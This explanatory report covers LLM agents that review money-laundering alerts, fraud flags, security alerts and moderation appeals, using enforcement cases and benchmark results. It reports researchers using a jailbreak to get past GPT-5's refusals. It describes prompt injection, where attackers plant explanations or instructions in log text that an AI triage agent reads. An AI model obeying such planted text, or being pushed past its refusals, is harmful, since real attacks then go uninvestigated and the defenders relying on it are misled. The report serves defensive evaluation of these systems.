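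The perfect score on true positives is also hard to interpret because Hawk gives percentages but no totals. If Alviere had ten true positives, an agent that misses one crime in ten would still have a 35% chance of escalating all of them. With 50, the chance would be about 0.5%. Hawk also doesn't say how it prevented the agent from seeing information that the bank added after the original decision. Torres and colleagues took care to keep later cases and outcomes out of the records their model could search.

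### Payments that never raised an alert

Even a perfect reviewer can't flag payments that never reach the monitoring system. In 2026 FinCEN announced a $125 million penalty against UBS Financial Services, the Swiss bank's American brokerage, for breaking anti-money-laundering law, the largest such penalty ever for a broker-dealer. Between January 2019 and June 2023, the company failed to properly monitor more than 61,500 foreign-currency transfers worth over $10.5 billion, according to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026).

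FinCEN had already penalised the company for the same weakness in 2018. The company had said it would have a new automated system by mid-2019 but did not introduce it until March 2021. Until then, staff checked transfers from commodities accounts once a quarter at best, using a report they compiled by hand from four systems. For ordinary brokerage accounts, the existing software monitored dollar amounts but not the identity or location of the foreign party.

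The new system had gaps too. The company connected it to a partial feed of transfers instead of the complete end-of-day feed. When the payments team changed a label from "FX RECEIVED" to "FX RCVD", transfers with the new label stopped reaching the monitoring system. The company had no process to catch transfers that the system couldn't handle. In a one-month sample, more than 5% of foreign-currency transfers were missing from the system, and about another 12% lacked some information about the other party. Monthly reports on the model's performance showed no problems, because no team was responsible for tracing the data back to its source.

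The one sign of trouble reviewers saw was that the handmade report sometimes included transfers from types of account it wasn't meant to cover. Staff closed these alerts as errors or out of scope without investigating them, and the company never checked whether any other system was properly monitoring the transfers. An AI agent with the same instructions would probably have closed the alerts too.

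FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, fined the company $20 million in a parallel case. It found that the company had given some customers risk ratings that were too low, so their transactions received less scrutiny. The company neither admitted nor denied the findings. In an AI chain, a rating that is too low can cause correlated errors. If the first layer uses the rating to set thresholds and the second uses it to judge alerts, both will be too lenient with the same customers.

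Starling Bank, a British digital bank, had a similar problem with name screening. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined it £29 million in 2024 for this and for opening accounts for high-risk customers after the bank had agreed not to. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes a configuration error, dating from July 2017, that led the bank to check individual customers against only 39 of the 3,088 names on the British sanctions list, those of UK citizens or residents. At least one sanctioned person opened an account.

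In January 2023 Starling discovered that its system had produced no sanctions alerts about individual customers for seven months. It fixed the error, screened its 3.5 million customers again and got about 48,000 alerts. An AI reviewer could not have made any mistakes on individual customers in that time, because it would have had no alerts to review. The bank kept no statistics on the number of sanctions alerts, and a weekly count would probably have revealed the fault much sooner.

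### What human reviewers miss

Banks that want to automate reviews can reasonably reply that people miss crimes too. In late 2020, staff at UBS Financial Services discovered that a coding error had prevented alerts on hundreds of transactions. The firm's investigators reviewed the transactions and filed no reports. FinCEN later found that they had done no meaningful analysis in some cases. One of those cases involved a customer whose owner was under investigation for money laundering and whose accounts a UBS affiliate had already decided to close.

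The amount of material is part of the problem. During a periodic review of another customer, a search returned more than 150 news articles, and staff read the first 25. An LLM agent could read all of them in minutes. When Starling checked nearly four million past payments against sanctions lists, it got 795,712 alerts, about one for every five payments. Few teams could review that many with equal care. The problem extends beyond these two companies. In a 2021 review of six digital and other new banks, the FCA found that some gave inconsistent or inadequate reasons for dismissing monitoring alerts.

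Enforcement cases show human reviewers at their worst, so they can't be used to compare an agent with a typical analyst. Neither test described above provides that comparison. Torres and colleagues compared their design only with other automated systems, and Hawk used the analysts' decisions as the correct answers. A fair comparison would give the agent and the analysts the same alerts with known outcomes.

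Even if an agent and a team of analysts missed the same share of crimes, their mistakes could have different effects. Analysts vary, so an explanation that satisfies one may not satisfy another. An agent that accepts a certain kind of false invoice will probably keep accepting it, and a launderer who discovers this can exploit it repeatedly. But a bank that finds the weakness can correct it for all future alerts at once, which is much harder with a large team.

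The risk also depends on the type of alert. Closing an alert automatically is easiest to justify when one reliable fact settles the question, such as a date of birth that conflicts with every date on a sanctions list. But a simple rule can often close those alerts without a language model. The agent would save the most time on alerts about the purpose of a payment, where its mistakes are hardest to detect.

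A bank could start by having the agent review alerts that analysts have already closed and send back the ones it finds suspicious. This could help the bank catch more crimes without letting the agent close any alerts itself. If the agent disagreed with 2% of closures, as at Alviere, analysts would have to reopen 20 of every 1,000 closed alerts. This would suit a bank that mainly worries about missed crimes, but it would add to the analysts' workload, which most banks are trying to reduce.

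## What happens when a second model releases payments that a fraud model stopped?

Banks often review money-laundering alerts after the money has moved, but a fraud model has to stop or allow a card payment while the customer is at the checkout, before anyone knows whether the payment is fraudulent. Clearing a fraud flag releases the payment, and if that decision is wrong, someone loses money straight away.

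Banks discover wrongly released payments more often than wrongly closed laundering alerts, because cardholders have good reason to dispute charges they don't recognize. A successful dispute reverses the payment, which is called a chargeback. When a bank blocks an honest customer's payment, the customer may complain or pay another way, but neither gives the bank proof that it was wrong.

### From a fast score to a phone call

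Stripe's fraud product, Radar, assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment in under 100 milliseconds, according to FF News' *Stripe Radar Now Protects ACH and SEPA Payments From Fraud*. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) describes a common setup in which the system approves payments with low fraud scores, blocks those with high scores and sends those in between to an analyst.

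A language model can take over part of the analyst's work, but it is much slower than the first layer. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested an LLM agent on payments from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. The agent typically took 1.3 seconds when it replied with only a risk level, and 47 seconds when it wrote out its reasoning first. The paper's design uses the short reply and sends the agent only payments that a faster model rates as risky or ambiguous.

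The agent compares each payment with up to 15 of the customer's recent ones and rates its risk from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 or 5 blocks the payment. A few fixed rules can then release some payments rated 4 and block some rated 3. If the software can't read the agent's reply, it allows the payment. This keeps a garbled reply from blocking an honest customer, but it can also let a fraudulent payment through without being assessed.

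The bank may also ask the customer. This is often slow because people overlook text messages or have to ring a call centre, according to SAS's *From fraud detection to fraud resolution* (2026). SAS describes an AI voice agent that starts work as soon as the detector raises a flag. Cardholders know whether they made a payment, which is information neither model had. Asking them works less well against scams, because a customer who has been tricked into paying will probably confirm the payment.

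*Doing good by fighting fraud* (2021) reports how many frauds an automated check released, a figure rarely available for newer systems. The check, Daredevil, verifies a customer's card through the phone's camera. Over three months, an app flagged 12,474 payments and used Daredevil to check them. Daredevil released 7,612, and only 12 of these led to chargebacks.

The paper calls this a false negative rate of 0.16%, but that is the share of released payments that were fraudulent, not the share of frauds that Daredevil released. The second figure depends on how many of the 4,862 blocked payments were fraudulent, which the app had no way to find out because those payments never took place. If 1,000 were fraudulent, Daredevil released 12 frauds out of 1,012, or about 1%. If 50 were, it released 12 out of 62, or 19%.

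### Blocked payments have no outcome

Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, in which a system's own decisions determine which outcomes it can observe. If either layer lets a fraudulent payment through, a dispute will probably reveal the mistake, but if both stop an honest payment, no outcome reveals the error and neither layer can learn from it. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) argues that blocked payments shouldn't count as labelled examples, because the company only suspects that they were fraudulent.

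Leaving blocked payments out of the training data causes a different problem. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk by Manapat, describes a fraud model that Stripe retrained after a year of blocking payments. The new model did much worse than the old one, although it used the same features and algorithm. Fraudsters had changed their behaviour somewhat, but Manapat didn't think this could explain such a large drop. The old model had blocked the payments it scored as most suspicious, so they were missing from the new model's training data.

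The labels that do arrive are late. A cardholder can take two months to notice and dispute a charge, so Stripe left a 60-day gap between its newest training data and the present. A lot of fraud can happen in that time. In one week of the Coinbase data, a single coordinated attack accounted for 206 of the 235 confirmed frauds.

Deng proves that a bank can't use old labels to guarantee today's error rate unless it also assumes some limit on how quickly fraud changes. Two banks could have identical records up to this morning, yet all of the payments that one approves automatically today could be honest and all of the other's fraudulent, and neither bank could tell from its records which case it was in.

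### Letting some suspicious payments through

Stripe's remedy was to release a small random share of the payments that its model would have blocked and see which ones customers disputed. Manapat explained the method with invented numbers. Out of a million payments, the model allows 900,000, of which 10,000 turn out to be fraudulent. It would block the other 100,000, but the company releases 5% of them at random. Of these 5,000 payments, 4,000 are fraudulent.

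Each released payment stands for 20 that the model would have blocked, so the company estimates that 80,000 of the 100,000 were fraudulent. The model's precision is therefore 80%, and it flags 80,000 of about 90,000 frauds, a recall of 89%. When the company trains its next model, it gives each of the 5,000 payments a weight of 20, so that the training data resemble what it would have seen if it had blocked nothing.

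The method is expensive because the company deliberately lets fraud through, in this example 4,000 frauds on top of the 10,000 it missed, an increase of 40%. Manapat recommended releasing more of the payments that the model is unsure about and very few of those with the highest scores, perhaps one in 10,000. But that one payment then counts as 10,000, and Stripe found that its estimates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day measurement period. Fraudsters also try the same card repeatedly, so a company should release or block a whole checkout session instead of deciding on each attempt separately.

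With a second layer, the company also needs to release a random sample of the payments that the reviewer would keep blocked. Suppose the reviewer releases 18,000 of 100,000 flagged payments, and customers later dispute 2,000 of them. These disputes alone don't show how much fraud the reviewer stopped. If the company also releases 5% of the other 82,000 and finds 3,900 frauds among those 4,100 payments, it can estimate that the reviewer caught 78,000 of the 80,000 flagged frauds, or 97.5%. It can also estimate that about 4,000 honest payments failed both checks.

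Analysts could instead examine a random share of the automatic decisions, which avoids deliberate losses but takes their time. When Deng simulated this on a public set of payments, the evidence was strong enough to automate 84.4% of decisions. Analysts still had to examine 24.1% of the payments, counting both the audits and the 15.6% that stayed in manual review. Analysts can also miss fraud, so their verdicts are less reliable than actual outcomes.

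The difference between observed and estimated errors matters when reading companies' claims. Stripe states in *Updates to Radar for LPMs and Billing coverage and pricing (October 2026)* (2026) that over three years its users' dispute rates fell by 17% on average and false positives halved. Stripe can count disputes, but it can only estimate false positives by making assumptions about payments that never happened.

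### How a reviewer's mistake becomes the detector's blind spot

Reviewers' verdicts are attractive training data because they arrive long before customers dispute payments. According to *FAA Framework* (2025), which proposes an LLM for investigating card fraud, the results of investigations usually become new rules or training examples for the detector. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a detector that combines two classifiers. One learns from investigators' verdicts on recent alerts, which helps it keep up with new kinds of fraud, and the other learns from labels that arrive later. If an LLM replaces the investigators, the first classifier will learn from the LLM's verdicts instead.

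Suppose criminals make 100 gift card purchases from hacked accounts with long, honest histories. The detector flags 90, and the reviewer releases 60 of those because the account histories look reassuring. If the bank records every payment that went through as genuine, the next detector is trained on 30 payments marked as fraud and 70 marked as genuine, including the 10 that the first detector missed.

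The new detector will probably learn the weakness that only the reviewer had at first, so it will flag fewer of these payments and the reviewer will have fewer chances to stop them. Even if the bank later buys a better reviewer, that reviewer won't receive the payments that the detector now allows.

Disputes can break the loop if the bank replaces the reviewer's verdict with the real outcome as soon as it arrives. But by then the bank may have retrained the detector several times, and some victims never notice a small charge. *FAA Framework* notes that many alert systems also send a random selection of payments for manual review, whatever their score. This could uncover the gift-card fraud if the person or model reviewing them doesn't have the same weakness.

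Upheld flags can also add errors to the detector's training data. If the bank records every blocked payment as fraud, the detector will be trained to block payments like the ones it blocked wrongly. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) simulated a similar process over several rounds of training. Judging by its own data, the simulated bank was wrongly flagging 5% of honest cases, but the true rate was much higher.

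In one version of Tan and colleagues' system, the LLM studied its past errors each week and wrote lessons that went straight into its instructions. It ended up blocking between 15% and 41% of payments, depending on which LLM was used, although only 5% were fraudulent. In their preferred design, the LLM can only propose rules, and ordinary software tests each rule against past payments whose outcomes are known before using it. This design blocked about 5% to 6% of payments.

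In the fourth case study in the HKMA's June 2026 report, shell companies were moving the proceeds of scams through a Hong Kong bank's commercial accounts. The bank built a model that passes or rejects each account application, or sends it to a person for review. It used the reviewers' verdicts to tune the model, which helped the model learn to reject suspected money mules, the people and companies that pass on criminals' money.

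People made the decisions in these cases, and their knowledge may well have improved the model. But the bank can't know what a rejected applicant would have done with an account. If the reviewers were too suspicious of a certain kind of honest business, the model may have learned to reject such businesses automatically.

This is also the bank, mentioned earlier, whose machine-learning model moved 42% of existing customers from medium to high risk. The bank investigated 70% of them and ended its relationship with 40% because of concerns about financial crime. The HKMA's wording leaves unclear whether the 40% refers to everyone in the group or only to those the bank investigated. For every 1,000 customers the model moved to high risk, the bank investigated 700 and dropped either 400 or 280.

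The bank's decision to drop a customer suggests that the rules had underrated the risk, but it doesn't prove that the customer committed a crime, and the bank can't see what the customer does after leaving. The figures also compare the model with the old rules, so they don't show whether the reviewers' feedback made the onboarding model more accurate.

### What tests of LLM reviewers have found

Tan and colleagues ran the most realistic test so far, using 16,140 real payments from nine weeks, 813 of them fraudulent. Their full system, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, caught 12.3 percentage points more of the fraud than a conventional classifier. The lead shrank to 3.7 points when they retrained the classifier monthly and let it block as many payments as the full system did, and a difference that small could be due to chance. The LLM's clearest advantage was against a coordinated attack,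 which it recognised from customers' recent behaviour without labelled examples.

Newer models were not better at this task. Without the extra rules, Sonnet 4.6's recall was 5 points higher than the original classifier's, but the recall of its successor, Sonnet 5, was 17 points lower. A company that upgrades its reviewer without retesting it could therefore release far more fraudulent payments.

The selective-labels problem limits this study too. All 16,140 payments in it were ones that Coinbase's existing system had allowed, because blocked payments have no outcomes to measure. The results therefore can't show how much fraud the LLM would release from the payments that Coinbase blocked.

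The study gives an idea of how much fraud the system missed because of the missing labels. To decide which payments rated 4 it could safely release, the system used the outcomes of payments rated 3. When the researchers gave it the true outcomes instead, it blocked about 76 more payments and caught about 22 more frauds, nearly 3% of all the fraud in the test.

In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) counted wrong releases directly, but on artificial data. An agent based on Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, reviewed 60 payments, half of them fraudulent, that a classifier had found hard to judge. The agent could look up each payment's details, the classifier's score and the reasons for it, the accounts' connections, and similar past cases. It judged 39 payments correctly, compared with 43 for the classifier alone.

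The classifier and the agent disagreed on eight payments, all of which the classifier had flagged and the agent chose to release. Six of the eight were fraudulent. The agent wrote a coherent explanation each time. In one case it noted that the receiving account had collected money from nine senders, but it judged the payment legitimate because the most similar past case had been legitimate. The agent could have escalated any of the 60 payments to a person but never did.

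Eight disagreements are too few to show that the agent makes decisions worse. If its changes were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur 29% of the time. Fraud is also much rarer in a real queue than in this sample, so a larger share of the agent's releases would be correct. But the result is a good reason to compare any reviewer's decisions with the classifier's before trusting the reviewer to overrule them.

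There is still little published evidence on LLMs in live fraud systems. Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, surveyed 18 sources on fraud and investigation. None gave a clear figure for the time or cost of each decision, or tested whether the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy. Tan and colleagues have since published times and costs, including about 1.8 cents per payment for Sonnet 4.6. But none of these studies reports how much real fraud an LLM released after a live system had blocked it.

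A payment company that already releases a random share of blocked payments could, at little extra cost, run the LLM in shadow mode on those payments, wait two months for disputes, and count the frauds that the LLM would have released.

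## How often do AI agents dismiss real attacks when they triage security alerts?

In tests with known attacks, AI agents have dismissed from almost none to 70% or more of the attack alerts, depending largely on their instructions, the model and whether they had to find the evidence themselves. In practice, a security team may discover a wrongly closed alert weeks later or never, because the intruder tries to stay unnoticed and there is no customer to report the problem, as there is with a fraudulent card payment.

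### The queue in a security operations centre

A security operations centre gathers records from an organisation's computers, accounts and network equipment into one searchable system. Detection rules scan these records and raise alerts. A first-level (tier 1) analyst triages an alert by looking up the user, machine and network address involved and checking what else happened around that time. The analyst may then escalate the alert to a more senior colleague.

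Yang and colleagues measured the security alert queue at a real centre, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) summarises their results. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. True attacks caused 0.01% of them, or roughly two to thirteen a day. Attempted attacks that compromised nothing caused another 27%, and 49% came from rules correctly matching activity that had a legitimate business reason.

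Human analysts miss attacks too. In *SIR-Bench*, a test from Amazon Web Services, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) estimate that second-level analysts under time pressure catch 85% to 90% of the attacks they review and correctly dismiss 70% to 80% of the harmless alerts. The paper doesn't describe the operational data behind these estimates, so they are only a rough guide.

Teams also leave many alerts uninvestigated. *Agentic SOC explained*, an overview by the security vendor Vectra AI, cites a 2026 survey that put the average organisation's share at about 28%. If teams skipped alerts at random and reviewed the rest as well as Begimher and colleagues estimate, they would catch 61% to 65% of the attacks in the queue. They presumably skip the least alarming alerts, so the real share of attacks caught should be higher.

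*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) gives a calculated example in which reviewing every alert cuts the false-alarm rate from 14.3% to 0.7% but also lowers the detection rate from 98.4% to 88.5%.

### One intrusion and five ways to investigate it

In October 2026 Tsegai and colleagues published ALERT-BENCH, a test that replays four days of network activity. The agent chooses its own searches. It can fetch related alerts, search for an address or user name, count alerts over a period, and look for unusual patterns, but it never sees the right answer.

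The attack produced 225 of the 1,247 alerts. Most came from the attacker looking for a way in, including 126 from guessing the names of hidden folders on a web server and 94 from searching for weaknesses in WordPress, a program for running websites. Three more came from scanning for open services, and two from the attacker gaining administrator rights.

The researchers compared five common ways of organising a model's reasoning. All five used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, with the same search tools. Some counts in the table are calculated from the rates that Tsegai and colleagues report.

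| Approach | How the model works | Attack alerts dismissed (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, choosing each one after seeing the last result | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority decision | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
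| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers questions to check its decision | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

Direct-Prompt, the simplest approach, performed best and cost the least. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert and missed 67 more attack alerts. But even Direct-Prompt dismissed alerts far too readily. It made one false escalation for 91 misses, and a miss can cost a company far more than the few minutes an analyst spends on a false escalation.

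The approaches missed many of the same attacks. All five dismissed 26 of the 225 attack alerts, compared with about nine expected if their errors had been independent. A team that escalated an alert whenever any of the five did would catch the other 199 (88%), but would also raise 143 false alarms.

Analysts can still catch an attack when an AI agent dismisses some of its alerts. All 225 alerts came from one attack, and Direct-Prompt sent 134 of them to analysts, who would probably have found the attacker. The miss rate matters most when an intruder is careful enough to trigger only one or two alerts.

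### Why the agents closed attack alerts

Tsegai and colleagues analysed the transcripts of all 6,235 investigations and found that the agents often took an empty search result as evidence that nothing had happened. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. For harmless alerts, the dismissal rate was nearly the same whether or not the searches found anything.

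An empty search result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong name or too short a period. ReAct was allowed more searches than Direct-Prompt but more often found no records, which helps explain why it did worse. When both found records, which happened for 120 attack alerts, they escalated similar numbers, 85 for Direct-Prompt and 79 for ReAct.

A team that looked only at overall accuracy might miss this habit. Across the five approaches, agents that found nothing in their investigations dismissed 937 alerts correctly and 211 wrongly, so they were right 82% of the time. But those 211 made up more than a third of all missed attacks. Some of these attacks may have left less evidence, so better searching might not have caught them all.

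Asking the model to check its own work made the results worse. Self-Refine corrected 16 errors but turned 79 correct decisions into errors. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 errors and introduced 132. Self-Refine's new errors were mostly harmless alerts that it escalated, and its false escalations rose from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification did more damage because the number of attack alerts it escalated fell from 121 to 67.

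In 74 of its 95 changes, Self-Refine had found no new record. The model had reread the same evidence alongside its earlier reasoning and reached a different conclusion, which was usually worse.

The agents also gathered no more evidence before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, although an analyst will catch a mistaken escalation and may never see a mistaken dismissal. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. Three of the other approaches also made fewer successful searches before dismissing, and only Direct-Prompt made as many before dismissing as before escalating.

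### AIDA and its stricter proof for dismissal

To fix these problems, Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis). It gives one language model the three separate roles of investigator, challenger and judge.

The investigator decides what to look up, and ordinary software runs each search. The software permanently records the result and whether the search found something, found nothing or failed. This guards against invented evidence. Elastic, which sells security software, warns that a model can label a malicious file clean after describing a lookup it never ran.

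The investigator must propose a decision after at most five searches and cite the evidence for it. The challenger receives the proposal and the evidence, but not the investigator's private reasoning. It can object that the evidence contradicts the proposal, or that a specific piece of missing evidence could change it.

The judge then compares the proposal and the challenge with the evidence. It needs concrete signs of malicious activity to escalate the alert, and either a positive innocent explanation or a sufficiently complete investigation to dismiss it. If something important is missing, it can order another round of searches, up to three rounds in total.

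In one case the investigator saw seven successful logins to an email account within three minutes and was 95% confident that they were an attack. The challenger pointed out that all seven came from the same internal address, that no login had failed, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The judge correctly dismissed the alert.

AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It escalated 230 alerts, 18.4% of the total, and only 12 of those were harmless. It ran more than twice as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, the reverse of the earlier pattern. The judge overruled the investigator 31 times and was right every time.

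These 31 corrections did not contribute to the fall in misses, because in all of them the investigator had marked a harmless alert for escalation. The judge cut false escalations from 43 to 12, but the investigator alone would have missed the same seven attack alerts.

A smaller experiment also supports this. Tsegai and colleagues removed roles from AIDA and ran each version on 300 alerts, 54 of which came from the attack.

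| Version | Attack alerts dismissed (of 54) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 246) |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator alone | 4 | 5 |
| Investigator and challenger, who decides | 3 | 9 |
| Investigator and judge | 2 | 4 |
| All three roles | 4 | 1 |

The differences in missed attacks are too small to mean much, but the investigator alone did as well as the full system with less than a fifth of the processing. Most of AIDA's advantage over the five approaches therefore came from its first step.

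That step differed from Direct-Prompt mainly in its instructions. The investigator was told that a wrong dismissal is much worse than a wrong escalation, that an empty search doesn't show that an alert is harmless, and that the text of a scanning alert may be the only evidence. The five approaches had the same tools, but Tsegai and colleagues don't report giving them the same instructions. A team that already uses an agent could try changing its instructions before adding a challenger and a judge.

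### How much the 3.1% proves

Two detection rules, both for web requests that a server had rejected, raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated only the alerts from these two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, although choosing the rules would have required seeing the results first. AIDA caught 96.9% with 12 false alarms, at about 11 cents per alert.

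The comparison shows that the test seldom required an agent to distinguish an attack from a harmless event that had triggered the same rule, which is much of a first-level analyst's job. The comparison is unfair to AIDA in one way, because nobody could have known beforehand which two rules to choose. At another organisation, broken links might trigger the same rules all day.

Of the five attack alerts that came from neither the folder guessing nor the WordPress scan, AIDA missed four, including one of the two in which the attacker gained administrator rights. Five alerts are too few for a reliable rate, and three of AIDA's seven misses overall had log lines identical to those of harmless events. Still, an attacker with administrator rights is a far more urgent problem than one guessing folder names.

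The researchers had also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording. They kept those alerts out of the final test, but the advice about scanning fits nearly every attack alert in that test. AIDA also did well with the same instructions on a second recording, which is reassuring because the attack was different and included password cracking and data theft. It missed one of about 20 attack alerts and escalated two of about 317 harmless ones.

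The one miss came from a shared blind spot. The investigator searched for a web address that the attacker had requested only once, so it found nothing except the original alert. Separate roles can catch bad reasoning, but the challenger and the judge had no source of facts beyond this thin evidence, and they agreed to close the case.

Results also varied widely with the model, so a team can't assume that the design will work with whichever model it already has. On the 300 alerts, AIDA had the same number of misses and false alarms with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, as with GPT-4.1. With the much larger GPT-OSS 120B it missed 39% of the attack alerts, and with Llama 3.1 8B it missed 91%.

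Attack alerts made up 18% of the test, but only 0.01% of the real queue that Yang and colleagues measured. At AIDA's error rate, a centre with 24,000 alerts a day would send analysts about 200 harmless alerts a day along with two alerts from real attacks.

It might also escalate most of the nearly 6,500 daily alerts about failed attempts, because ALERT-BENCH counts scanning as something to escalate. Many real analysts close such alerts, since strangers scan public websites all the time. The five approaches' miss rate may be high partly because they also close these alerts, which the benchmark counts as misses.

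### Newer models, selected evidence

Tests of newer models give much lower miss rates. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) introduced SIABench, which includes 135 alerts about network traffic. In the larger of its two alert sets, with 50 attacks and 50 false alarms, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet caught every attack but mistook four false alarms for attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5 missed two attacks and correctly dismissed every false alarm.

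The second set had 30 false alarms but only five attacks. Each of the four models caught four of the attacks. With so few attacks, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 30% to over 99%, so the result is very weak evidence of how often the models miss attacks. Jajodia and colleagues don't say whether the models all missed the same attack.

SIABench also makes the work easier by giving each agent a file with the relevant network traffic. An agent in ALERT-BENCH has to search the records of a whole organisation for evidence, and many investigations failed at that step. Because SIABench differs from ALERT-BENCH in both the model and how the agent gets its evidence, the results can't show which difference reduced the misses. Running a current model through ALERT-BENCH with the original five approaches would help settle this.

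The same models did worse when they had to reconstruct a whole incident. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best of eleven, answered every question correctly in only 8 of 25 incidents. GPT-5 at first refused some of the material as a policy violation, so the researchers used a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions) to make it continue. A security team would need to make sure a refusal sends the alert to a person instead of closing it.

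Begimher and colleagues' agent had to search cloud records itself, yet it missed only 14 of 475 simulated attacks (2.9%). It also upheld 85 of 319 harmless alerts (27%), so a low miss rate is possible if a team is willing to read many false alarms. The researchers built both the agent and the test, and they tested no other agent.

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) used real investigations from companies' security centres. Its system sends each alert to one or more specialised agents, for example for unusual logins or changed passwords, and escalates the alert if any agent finds a problem. On alerts that deserved action, the system's F1 score was 0.78, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools, but it took two and a half minutes per alert instead of 45 seconds.

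Wei and colleagues don't report the share of attacks that CORTEX missed. If all its escalations were correct, an F1 score of 0.78 would mean that it dismissed 36% of the alerts that deserved action, and fewer if some escalations were false alarms.

They also report that the "false-positive rate" fell from 24.9% to 14.2%. But they define this rate in terms of wrongly dismissed alerts, which are misses, not false positives. Read literally, the 14.2% figure would mean that about one in seven dismissed alerts should have stayed open. Four of the seven researchers work for Fluency Security, a security vendor.

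Some of the evidence is much weaker. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that an LLM agent achieved perfect precision and recall on six artificial alerts, and concludes that such agents can reduce missed detections.

### What vendors' closure rates measure

Companies that sell AI triage tend to advertise how many alerts their systems close. UnderDefense's *AI SOC in 500 Real Incidents* (2026) states that the company's system closes more than 95% of investigations as false positives. This percentage doesn't measure how often the system dismisses real attacks, because a system that closed every investigation as a false positive would score 100%.

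UnderDefense also ran its system on 12,000 of a customer's investigations over two weeks and found that the AI agreed with the customer's own team 99.3% of the time, which leaves about 84 disagreements. The AI's miss rate depends on what those disagreements were. If they were all alerts that the team upheld and the AI closed, the AI would have missed 14% of what the team caught if the team upheld 600 alerts, and 84% if it upheld only 100. If they were all extra alerts that the AI escalated, it missed nothing that the team found.

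UnderDefense's AI decides the outcome of the 95% of investigations that the system closes by itself, even though the company describes its approach as "AI collects context; you decide." A person still decides on drastic steps such as cutting off a user's access.

Most security teams are more cautious than the advertising suggests. In the survey of 250 people that Vectra AI cites, 57% of the teams using AI had a person review every AI verdict before closing the alert, and 5% had no formal way of checking the verdicts. An AI vendor commissioned the survey.

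*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulates the effect of automating most alert reviews. When a person reviewed every alert, the team contained 32 of 73 attack cases, with a median time of 28.7 minutes. In the automated version, a confident "malicious" verdict cut off the affected user or machine at once, a "benign" verdict closed the alert, and a person reviewed the rest. The median time fell to 8.9 minutes and human reviews fell from 76 a day to 6, but the team contained only 17 cases.

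The automated version also took about two wrongful actions a day, such as cutting off an engineer who was working on an incident. The study concludes that automation suits a narrow set of actions that do little damage if they are wrong. Closing an alert is risky by that standard, because a mistake can leave a real attack uninvestigated.

### Text that the attacker writes

Security logs contain a lot of text that outsiders choose, such as the web addresses they request, the user names they try and the names of the files they send. An agent investigating an alert reads this text as evidence, so an attacker can use it to plant an innocent-looking explanation or instructions to the agent. Security researchers call planting instructions this way prompt injection.

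This kind of persuasion doesn't work on a fixed detection rule, which raises the alert whatever else the text contains. The attacker then has to mislead only the reviewer that can close the alert. AIDA's challenger might detect that nothing else in the records supports an explanation, but it reads the same text as the investigator and could be misled in the same way.

Vectra AI points out that intruders also sometimes switch off logging or tamper with records in transit to the monitoring system, and that an agent may not notice the missing data. An agent that treats a search with no results as a sign that no attack occurred would be especially easy to fool.

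Tsegai and colleagues and Wei and colleagues acknowledge the danger of manipulated evidence, but neither group measured how often manipulation would succeed. The recordings behind ALERT-BENCH date from 2022 or earlier, so the attackers in them were almost certainly not trying to deceive an AI reviewer. The benchmark's miss rates could therefore underestimate how often AI agents would miss attackers who are.

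A security team can reduce the risk by requiring every closed alert to be supported by a record that the attacker is unlikely to have written, such as an approved maintenance request or a staff directory entry. Tsegai and colleagues suggest giving AIDA access to such records, mainly to help it recognise legitimate activity.

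## What happens when AI both removes posts and reviews the removals?

When a platform uses the same AI model both to remove a post and to judge the appeal, or uses two models with the same training, the second decision will often repeat the first. The main public example is Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and is replacing many of its human reviewers with language models. Meta says people still make the final decision when a user appeals the loss of an account, but many users describe appeals that seemed automatic.

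### The four steps of moderation

Moderation starts when software or another user flags a post. A reviewer decides whether the post breaks the platform's rules. The platform may then delete the post, show it to fewer people or penalise the account. Finally, the user can appeal.

Meta has long relied on people to review posts that its AI systems and users have flagged. Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* describes thousands of contractors around the world who do this work.

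Penalties can include a permanent ban, according to *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. Many violations result in a strike, which expires after a year, and an account with enough strikes is banned permanently. A single violation that Meta considers egregious, such as a serious threat of violence, can lead to an immediate permanent ban. Instagram has no temporary suspensions for breaking the rules, so a user can go from a block on live broadcasting straight to a permanent ban.

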